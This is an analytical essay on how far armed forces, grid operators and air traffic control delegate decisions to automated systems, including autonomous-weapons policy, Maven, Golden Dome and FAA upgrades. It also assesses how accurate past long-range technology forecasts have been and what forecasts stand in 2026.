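Trusting an automated system too much is also dangerous. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot was a mature weapon with trained crews, but they had only moments to decide whether the computer had identified a threat correctly.

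### Decisions reserved for people

The Department of Defense's main rule on weapons that select their own targets is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version that took effect on 25 January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

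The directive is less restrictive than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Proposed autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials unless they qualify for an exemption. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks. The revision added a flowchart for the review and a working group to manage it, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

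The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires all weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said in 2016 that this standard was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Forecasters therefore can't use the directive to predict when control will be delegated, since officials could approve one weapon next year and refuse a similar one for decades.

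The 2023 text may also change quickly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, so readers may need to check for a newer version. US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems.

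Governments have set a firmer limit for nuclear weapons. After meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The statement is a political commitment with no inspections or penalties. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it does not rule out AI in the warning and planning systems that would inform a president. A president who has only a few minutes to respond to a machine's warning may formally make the decision but have little basis for rejecting the warning.

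The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put a similar limit into American law. Its draft defence bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require other autonomous weapons to have a means of intervention and a record of how they chose their targets. The draft does not include a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which was proposed in a separate bill. The House and the Senate are negotiating a final defence bill, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports.

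### What software decides in late 2026

Power grid operators delegate the most to automatic systems. Software corrects the output of generators every few seconds without human approval, and protective relays disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second. In the large American electricity markets, an optimisation program calculates about every five minutes how much each power station should produce, and the instructions go out electronically. Operators supervise these programs and can override them. They also make most decisions about switching lines, calling on extra reserves in an emergency and cutting off customers when automatic defences aren't enough.

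In air traffic control, computers track aircraft, predict their paths and warn of conflicts, but controllers still decide which aircraft should turn or climb, and send the instruction by voice or text. The exception is the last half-minute or so before a possible collision, when collision avoidance equipment on the aircraft directs the pilots. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after a controller told one crew to descend while its equipment was signalling a climb. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the equipment. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre, so a narrow form of delegated control already exists.

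The best-known American command software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It recognises objects in images and helps staff turn them into targets, but it does not have authority to order a strike. An official quoted by Steckler says that image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

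US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If the figures are comparable, Maven could process targets about 15 times faster than the military struck them, so finding targets was probably not the main limit. That speed also makes human approval harder. Checking 5,000 targets for five minutes each takes 417 hours, or about 52 people working eight-hour shifts, and with fewer people or less time, approval becomes a formality. These figures don't measure how many targets were correct. An airstrike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 175 children and teachers, is under formal investigation.

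The Army uses generative AI in a similar advisory role. Osborn reports in *C-2 Essay* that staff in the Pacific use it to prepare mission analysis and threat scenarios, while commanders still make the decisions. The article relies mainly on Army officers and a supplier, so it is better evidence of the Army's policy than of how closely staff check the results. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking detection to attack should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the directive's definitions, a missile can count as semi-autonomous because a person selected its target, even if software proposed the target and ranked it first.

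Some weapons can already attack without an operator. The US Navy's Phalanx guns have been able to detect and fire at incoming missiles automatically since 1980. Israel's Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, could find and attack radar transmitters by itself. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Other weapons are capable of more autonomy than their users allow. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack.

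Coordinating a whole force is much less advanced. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes autonomous guidance for drones, called the state of drone swarming "overstated". At least one pilot still controls each swarm in Ukraine.

### When the delay shrinks

Ukraine now takes as little as two weeks to test and approve an unmanned system, down from an average of one to two years before 2022. The calculation above explains part of the change. If a cheap drone can fail one time in five and still be worth using, about 15 flights without a failure are enough to approve it. A soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using a system when something goes wrong with it.

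The war also provides many trials, because Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day. If they all ran the same software and somebody recorded every result, eight hours would provide the 3,000 trials needed to test for a failure rate of 0.1%. In practice the drones differ and many fail, but engineers still learn what went wrong far sooner than they could on a test range. Grid operators and air traffic controllers can't collect failures this way, because each one would harm customers or passengers.

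Jamming is another reason to delegate, since a drone that has lost its radio link must either act alone or abort its mission. The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300 each. According to a March 2025 estimate, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, although their strikes remained imprecise. The pilot usually selects the target first and delegates only the last part of the flight. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that machines could not yet replace them.

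Steckler considers what would happen to each of his eight barriers if the United States entered a total war with a country as strong as China:

| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object recognition performs about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | Ukrainian leaders at first resisted cheap piloted drones | Resistance early on, then change under pressure |
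| Bureaucracy | Two offices split the purchase of one drone between aircraft and munition | Much faster decisions |
| Politics | Committees in Congress repeatedly blocked the retirement of an old drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | Drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but missing components stay missing |
| Testing | Tests take 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft | Faster, with some minimum of safety |
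| Integration | Replicator's drones arrived without new doctrine | Still complex, whatever the urgency |
| Human oversight | Clearance to fire took up to an hour in Afghanistan | Some steps faster, but people probably still approve force |

These are one author's judgements, and there has been no such war to test them against. The last row is the least certain, because an attack too fast for people to follow would give commanders a strong reason to delegate. Even in Ukraine, urgency doesn't remove every delay. The United States agreed to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters in May 2023, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and pilots needed several more months before they could fly them consistently. In the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire.

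Competition can shorten the delay without a war at home. The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying war is changing faster than "the process to support it". Two days earlier he had signed a memo on counter-drone equipment, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using a system, legal reviewers have ten days, and safety reviews may not be repeated unless a material change creates new risk. The memo gets equipment to units sooner but doesn't change the rules on operational use, so it gives the machines no more authority.

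Software upgrades can avoid much of the remaining delay. When Claude raised Maven's capacity fivefold, the military already had the platform, the data connections and trained users. A future upgrade could in principle turn a program that recommends actions into one that carries them out, and installing it might take only days. Testing the new version would take longer, unless officials decided that the test results from the old version were sufficient.

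A crisis can also speed up permission in civilian systems. Before the 2025 blackout, many Spanish wind and solar plants had electronics that could help control voltage, but the plants ran in a fixed mode that did not respond to voltage changes. Spain's voltage-control rules dated from 2000. The regulator approved new ones in June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout, but each plant still had to pass tests before it could provide voltage control.

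## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

The late programmes in earlier sections are individual cases, so they can't give an overall success rate. Several researchers have tried to find one by scoring whole collections of old forecasts. For forecasts more than ten years ahead, their figures range from 14% to 76% correct. How the researchers counted matters, because a planner would ignore long-range dates if they believed the 14% figure but might base a budget on them if they believed the 76% figure.

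### A hundred innovations before 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* and found that fewer than half had been achieved by then.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that Albright judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1 to 5, and Albright counted it as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant one that might still happen, and a 4 or 5 meant one that was wrong or absurd.

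This rule is strict. If seven experts give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. A forecast that one expert doubts can pass only if another expert finds it remarkable. The 45% may therefore understate how many of the innovations existed by 2000.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. The four best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and television broadcasts direct from satellites to homes. The four worst included human hibernation and inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

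Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. The trend is good evidence for predictions that computers will become common. It is weaker evidence for predictions of a system that commands interceptors, because other things besides the price of computing had to improve.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser rejects a weaker reading of this claim because Kahn and Wiener gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" items odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%, so they must have considered the items on the main list more likely than that.

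A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave all 100 innovations a 90% chance would score

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

while someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25. Kahn and Wiener picked a good many real innovations, but a reader who took their confidence at face value would have done worse than one who tossed a coin. (They also wrote that their book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, which Muehlhauser finds hard to square with a list like this.)

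### How 14% and 76% can both be right

The 14% comes from Fye and colleagues, whose data grew out of a project for the Pentagon. New Space Economy, a trade website, describes Carie Mullins's 2012 report on that project. Analysts went through 300 documents, extracted 2,279 forecasts and found 2,092 specific enough to assess. They were able to check 1,055 of these against later evidence. The forecasts they could check were probably more accurate than the rest, if machines that were built leave more records than those that weren't.

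Fye's team counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast range on either side of the predicted year. Kott and Perconti report that about 38–39% of forecasts with ranges of up to ten years met this standard, as did 14% of those with ranges of 11 years or more. Fye's team excluded ranges above 20 years as outliers, so the 14% figure does not directly measure the accuracy of forecasts made 30 years ahead.

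Kott and Perconti's own figure of 0.76 comes from a quite different test. Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army made 637 assessments of the 81 statements about 2020, scoring each from 0 to 1. A statement scored 1 if the system it described was qualified, on sale or in experimental use by 2020, and 0.5 if it was "half true". Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

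The 1964 forecast for air traffic shows how much the scoring rule matters. RAND's automation panel forecast that computers would track all aircraft and predict their paths by 1974. Because the forecast looked ten years ahead, Fye's rule allows three years either way, from 1971 to 1977. Kott and Perconti's rule counts only what existed by 1974.

| Possible outcome | Within 30% of the range | Qualified system by the date |
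|---|---|---|
| Complete system in 1968 | Wrong, six years early | 1 |
| Complete system in 1973 | Right | 1 |
| Complete system in 1976 | Right | 0, or part marks for what existed in 1974 |
| Airliners under radar control, but not all aircraft | Wrong | Perhaps 0.5 |
| No system | Wrong | 0 |

The fourth row is close to what happened in the United States. The panel gets no credit under one rule and half credit under the other, although nobody disputes the facts. Half credit can also be counted as a full success later in the analysis. Kott and Perconti report that 66 of their 81 statements, or 81%, scored at least 0.5, but only 59, or 73%, scored above 0.5.

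The difference grows with the range of the forecast. One of the statements, from a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield by 2020. Kott and Perconti date the forecast to 1999, which gives it a range of 21 years, so under Fye's rule it would count as correct if it came true between roughly 2014 and 2026. American forces already had networked computers in many of their vehicles when they invaded Iraq in 2003. The forecast would therefore be wrong by about a decade under Fye's rule but entirely right under the other.

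The early arrival is hardly a fault in O'Hanlon's forecast, since he was describing what armies would have in 2020, not when they would first have it. A 2018 study of long-range forecasts by Mullins, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, treated every forecast as a claim about timing, which creates problems of this kind. Muehlhauser reviewed the study for the foundation in 2019 and advised against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because the method led to verdicts that made little sense.

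A timing rule can also be too generous. The forecasts collected for that study include one from 1972 that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level around 2005, so the forecast as written was wrong. But under a rule that allows an error of 30% of the forecast's range, which is more than eight years for a 28-year range, it would count as correct.

Different scoring rules don't explain the whole gap between 14% and 76%. Fye's team found that events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. If that was also true of their long-range forecasts, counting every event that happened by its predicted date, as Kott and Perconti did, would raise the 14% to about 50% at most, and to less if some of the events never happened.

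Partial credit and the choice of forecasts could each explain some of the remaining difference. Kott and Perconti drew on a handful of publications and dropped statements that were too vague. Information technology was the subject of 38 of the 81 they kept, and Fye's team also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. No one has scored the same forecasts under both rules, which would show how much each factor contributes.

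### What the military writers got right

Command and control was one of the stronger categories in Kott and Perconti's study, with an average of 0.81. The paper's appendix shows that the forecasts in this category were mostly about things other than battle management by machine, so the figure is less relevant to that subject than it looks.

It lists 16 statements under command and control. Most describe data warehouses, links between networks, helmet displays and the shared battlefield picture mentioned in the first section. Only two come close to describing machines that direct a force. One is about the hovering weapons that would defend troops within seconds, and the other is about a network of sensors and weapons able to destroy an enemy beyond the range of his tactical weapons. Neither includes software that would choose which weapon attacks which target.

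An average of 0.81 over 16 statements is about 13 points. Even if both statements about machines had scored zero, 13 of the other 14 could have made up that total. The average is therefore evidence that people can foresee better communications, but very little evidence about when a computer will run a battle.

Several statements elsewhere in the list do concern machines that act by themselves, including a gun that finds a target and fires automatically, submunitions that home in on a tank, and swarms of armed drones that destroy many ground targets. Most of these are single weapons, and only the swarms would need much coordination.

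The assessors mostly gave full marks to two forecasts about ground robots: that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, and that a robotic vehicle would serve as a scout. Over the same years, the armed forces missed Congress's goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. These results are consistent because a few experimental vehicles satisfy Kott and Perconti's rule, while Congress's goal required converting a large part of the fleet.

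Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, uses the study to argue that armies should forecast technology systematically. He says the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology for its Future Combat Systems programme was decades away. But the 1990s forecasts he scores highly included many networks and robots like those the programme needed. Those forecasts were for 2020, and the Army cancelled the programme in 2009. A forecast of what will exist by 2020 can be accurate without showing whether the same technology will be available ten years earlier.

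Kott and Perconti also compared the 38 informational statements, which averaged 0.87, with 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection, which averaged 0.65. By their test, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time. The test treats the statements as independent, which is doubtful because about a dozen of the informational statements became true together once armies had a digital network that covered the battlefield.

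Contradictions also lowered the score for physical technology. The lowest-scoring category, weapons that attack targets in direct view, averaged 0.50. One writer expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. Writers disagreed about electromagnetic guns in the same way. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, so these four of the category's nine statements could earn no more than two points in total.

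Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' conditions, which made the test harder in one respect. They also appear to have scored the statements about two years before the target date, since their paper came out in 2018. A technology could still have arrived in those two years.

More seriously, as they acknowledge, they did not count the technologies nobody foresaw. A writer who names ten technologies, eight of which arrive, scores 80%, even if the list missed 32 other important technologies that arrived over the same period. None of the 81 statements is about software that learns from examples, which now recognises targets for the Maven system. A planner who relied on this accurate forecast in 1999 and funded everything on the list would still have missed the method that mattered most for this subject.

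*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, repeats the 2018 accuracy figure of "76% or better", so it should probably not count as a second, independent result.

O'Hanlon supplied more of the statements than any other writer, and Kott and Perconti had to ignore his lengthy discussion of how uncertain they were. In a 2018 paper for the Brookings Institution, he reviewed his own forecasts for 2000–2020 and concluded that most had held up. He knew better than any outsider what he had meant, but an author is also the person most likely to interpret their own forecasts generously.

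### Missing baselines

A success rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Anyone could score 100% by predicting only near-certainties, such as that the world's population will be above five billion in ten years. Ideally, the scorer would compare the forecasts with a baseline, such as a simple extension of past trends or a poll of educated people taken the day the forecasts were made. Muehlhauser found that this was rarely possible for old long-range forecasts. Fye's team did compare its results with random guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by how the team modelled those guesses.

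Kott and Perconti cite a study that allows a rough comparison with chance. In 1981 its organisers collected 18 scenarios for mental health care, nine predicted to occur within thirty years and nine predicted not to. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, although 18 scenarios are too few to show how much. A forecast of no change in every case might have been harder to beat than coin tosses.

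Muehlhauser had hoped to learn how far his foundation could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. He concluded that we can learn little of value from past forecasting exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to score. One of his examples is a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet fulfilled this forecast depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

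Even precise forecasts can be difficult to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Mullins's study found two sources for the true number, but they disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasts about automation could have the same problem. If a forecaster today predicts the share of air traffic instructions that software will issue in 2045, somebody has to keep measuring that share in the same way for two decades.

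Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether their confidence was justified. Being right about half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because as far as Muehlhauser could find, the people who ran or paid for the best-known long-range studies never went back to check them.

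His criticisms apply to the good results as much as the bad ones, so they are a reason to doubt both the 76% and any claim that the 14% proves long-range forecasting is impossible.

### Forecasts with probabilities attached

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself. From the late 1980s he asked experts for probabilities on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he could compare the experts with random choice. His 2005 results are usually cited for the claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance after five years. Muehlhauser points out that the drop was smaller than this claim had led him to assume, and that only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by then.

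Many more long-range forecasts have since reached their target dates. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered rare events that develop slowly, in particular whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would change.

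AUC measures the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and the specialists' lead grew as the forecasts looked further ahead. Border changes were harder to predict. Even five-year forecasts scored only 0.86, and specialists had no advantage.

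These results are much better than the pessimists would have expected. Tetlock and his colleagues think the questions were probably easier than those in other tournaments, and that the professionals who took part were probably unusually good.

AUC also measures only how well forecasts are ranked. If a forecaster divides every probability by ten, the AUC stays the same, though the forecasts are now badly calibrated. A specialist in 1988 could score well by ranking North Korea above Belgium without any idea of when either would build a bomb. Similarly, experts on automation may be able to predict which jobs armed forces and grid operators will hand to machines first without being able to predict when that will happen.

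Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, found that Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its own grants were no less accurate at longer horizons. This finding needs some caution because the staff member who made a prediction usually scored it as well. A Forecasting Research Institute tournament, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, should provide a better test of whether accuracy has to fall with range. It collected forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 so that researchers can see whether people who do well on near dates also do well on distant ones. The full comparison will not be available until mid-century.

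### The argument over futurists

In June 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* to answer people who dismiss claims about the long-run effects of AI because they believe futurists have always been wrong. It reports on predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for their fiction, which meant they hadn't been selected for the accuracy of their predictions. Arb Research, a consultancy, searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead.

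| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right, leaving out unclear ones | Right among difficult ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky rates Asimov's forecasting record as impressive, Clarke's as fairly solid and Heinlein's as bad. He thinks modern AI forecasts, which involve far more work, should do at least as well as these writers' casual remarks. He considers Kahn and Wiener absurdly overconfident, but he thinks their 45% hit rate is respectable for predictions that were far from obvious.

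The shares in the table depend on some generous choices. They fall to 35%, 40% and 28% if the unclear predictions count as wrong. More importantly for this subject, most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb generally gave them the average range of the same author's dated predictions. A high score is therefore much better evidence that a writer could guess what would eventually exist than that he could guess when.

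Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, reached the opposite conclusion later that year. He checked the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Among those whose predictions were concrete enough to score, no one was right more than 10% of the time. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%.

Kurzweil claims 86% accuracy for his predictions. Admirers reach that figure by counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as essentially correct because they were off by only a year or two. Karnofsky relies on two other assessments, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false, but among those for 2019, the false outnumbered the true by almost three to one. Scores for Kurzweil's record range from 7% to 86%, partly because the lists of predictions differ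 but mainly because some scorers read them more generously than others.

Luu particularly objects to counting "weakly true" predictions as successes, since a prediction that is only weakly true is false as written. He shows the effect using nine predictions about computing that the software engineer Steve Yegge made in 2004, a set Luu likes. They score 4.5 out of 9 when read as written, but 7 or 8 if being right about the direction is enough.

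Luu's strict reading is better for planners who need a date, because they can't use a prediction that is only broadly right. But his choice of people is weaker than Karnofsky's. Futurists become well known partly by making bold claims, so a list of famous ones will contain many bad forecasters. Luu also picked his examples of good forecasters from memory, which he says could bias the comparison.

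Futurists may also tend to predict technologies too early. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post by someone who had read many old predictions, gives that impression, though it also suggests that futurists judge what is feasible far better than most people. Kurzweil's record fits this pattern, as do most of the dates from RAND and DARPA. Fye's team found no such bias in its much larger collection of forecasts. People who write books about the future or ask Congress to fund new technology may just be more impatient than those who make ordinary technical forecasts.

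Luu's most useful finding is that the accurate forecasters knew their subject in detail and reviewed their mistakes. The poor ones applied one large idea to everything, most often that computing would keep improving exponentially. Many still relied on that idea around 2000, when engineers were already teaching undergraduates that faster processors would soon be much harder to build.

A perfect record can also come from caution. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, though Luu thought Caplan would probably lose an open one on global temperature. Luu explains that Caplan mostly waits for someone to say something rash and then bets against it. This is a good way to win bets, but someone using it would never have predicted a large change before it was nearly certain.

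Forecasters can predict a trend correctly and still be wrong about its consequences. Patrick Dixon, the most accurate futurist Luu scored, correctly predicted that telephone lines would become much cheaper, but concluded that households would install many of them. He also expected mobile phones to spread even faster than they did, which would have left households with little use for the extra lines.

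## Forecasts standing in 2026

As of late 2026, officials who run programmes give dates at most about nine years away, and analysts who look twenty years ahead mostly avoid naming a year. Readers who want a long-range date for a coordinating system therefore tend to take one from forecasts of general AI.

### Twenty years ahead, without a year

Michael O'Hanlon, whose forecasts for 2020 made up much of Kott and Perconti's collection, published a new set in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (O'Hanlon, 2018). He sorts 39 kinds of technology by how fast he expects each to improve, starting from the limits of physics and research already under way. "Moderate" means gains of up to a few tens of percent by 2040, "high" means perhaps 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" means that forces will be able to do important things on the battlefield that they can't attempt now. He thinks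 2020 to 2040 may well bring faster change than the previous two decades, with computers, robotics and AI among the main reasons.

These ratings are hard to turn into a date for battle management, because "revolutionary" could describe both software that proposes a plan for 1,000 drones and software that carries out the plan without being asked.

O'Hanlon's own record suggests where such forecasts go wrong. In 2000 he expected revolutionary change in only two of 29 fields, computer hardware and software, and he later decided that robotics belonged with them. In his retrospective for Brookings (2018), he adds that he did not adequately foresee how vulnerable better computers would make their users to cyberattack. He thinks scientists' inventions are partly foreseeable twenty years ahead, but how armed forces will combine and use them is much harder to predict. In the first section's terms,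 he trusts his estimate of C more than his estimate of D.

The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* charts experts' views on when six large trends will mature, including the "race for AI and quantum superiority". Its chapter on AI repeats an estimate that reliable quantum computing will be available by 2029, but gives no year for the improvements it forecasts in command and control. It also notes that allied militaries require people "in the loop" because AI is still imperfect. That describes policy in 2025 and doesn't predict how long the policy will last.

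*A Critical View Of NATO’s Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* objects that NATO did not disclose how many experts it surveyed or how it chose them. Gordon and Helmer published both details for their panel in 1964, so it is easier to assess in this respect than NATO's. Wilton Park, a British conference centre, describes the scientist's job at a NATO workshop as estimating when each capability will mature. Even a full set of such estimates would at most predict when a system will be qualified.

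### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Like the Strategic Defense Initiative, it needs software that can manage a battle within minutes. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, promised a "layered, integrated, and automated" shield (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*).

In May 2025 Trump said the shield should be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. The Pentagon now plans two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due in 2028, will mostly connect equipment the armed forces already have. It is meant to stop a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue" state. The second, due in 2035, adds technology such as directed-energy weapons and new sensors.

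Trump's order called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including attacks from Russia and China. The Golden Dome programme office says it is on schedule, but the full system is now expected about six years after the first publicly announced date. Officials have kept the 2028 date by applying it to a more limited goal.

The 2035 date is less reliable than the 2028 one because engineers still have to develop some of the parts. Twelve contractors for the space-based interceptors had passed ground tests by August 2026, the first of four milestones. Flight tests start in 2027, and large production contracts will follow only if Guetlein's office thinks the weapons are feasible.

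The programme has tested its command-and-control software twice, in December 2025 and in summer 2026, according to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*. Its deputy director says the software "passed with flying colors", but few details are public. If each test was a single pass-or-fail trial, two passes would not rule out, at 95% confidence, a system that fails three times in four. Guetlein says the office is keeping the design secret from adversaries. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the "automated" software would fire by itself or wait for an officer's approval.

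Both dates depend on funding. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, or $18.5 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully carries out Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $60 billion a year. Guetlein says outside estimators don't understand the design, while the budget office says the Pentagon refused to brief it.

For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome, nearly all of it through a special budget bill that the Senate majority leader has called unlikely. Senate appropriators have proposed a little over half that amount, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). In August Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding,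 general warns*, 2026). His deputy said in November that she was not worried, because the 2026 money was already under contract. She may be right about 2028, but the 2026 money can't pay for nine years of work.

### The air traffic system

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is trying again to replace its air traffic equipment. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) divides the plan into two phases. The first covers radios, radars, weather systems and training, and should finish by December 2028. The second covers new automation to track aircraft and optimise traffic, for which the FAA says it needs about $10.2 billion. The agency has no start or finish date for that phase.

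The plan gives no date for the only part that resembles a coordinating system. Given what happened to the Advanced Automation System, the agency may be right not to predict one.

The first phase is already behind schedule. In February 2026 the FAA planned to install 612 radars by June 2028. By September it had moved the date to September 2028, and CAPA's *US FAA delays completion of RSR installations to Sep-2028* (2026) reports that the agency's head blamed supply chains. Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months* reports that 1.6% of the installations, or about ten radars, were complete. The FAA would have to install the remaining 600 or so at a rate of about 25 a month to finish in two years. Installers usually speed up after a slow start, so the new date might still be met.

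GAO is more worried about coordination between projects. The FAA has 11,389 separate project schedules and no master schedule that links them, so several crews may need to work at the same control centre at once. Eight months after Peraton won the contract to coordinate the work, officials were reportedly considering taking away part of its role (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor*).

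The FAA wants AI in its new air traffic control system. FedScoop's *FAA tech teams to partner with AI vendors on customized ATC software* (2026) describes simulated copies of the national airspace, built from more than 20 years of data, that could find conflicts in future schedules. The project had no funding in April. Its job would also be much easier than a controller's, because moving a departure by ten minutes before anyone boards is far less urgent than turning two aircraft away from each other.

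### Borrowed dates

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is probably the best-known forecast of rapid progress. In it, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 and then speed up AI research, which leads to superintelligence within about a year. The scenario describes one way events could go, and its authors' median dates were somewhat later.

The group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario put its programming milestone 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, reaching it would take 35 months, until March 2028. The group made a larger revision in December 2025, when it published a new model that put full automation of programming about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group expected less help from AI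 before that point. In spring 2026, it moved its dates earlier.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has one question on when "weakly general" AI will arrive and another on when the first general AI system will. A system can qualify as weakly general by passing language tests and an exam and succeeding at a video game. A general system must also assemble a model car. Neither question covers power grids or weapons. The median forecasts have recently been in the late 2020s for weakly general AI and the early 2030s for general AI.

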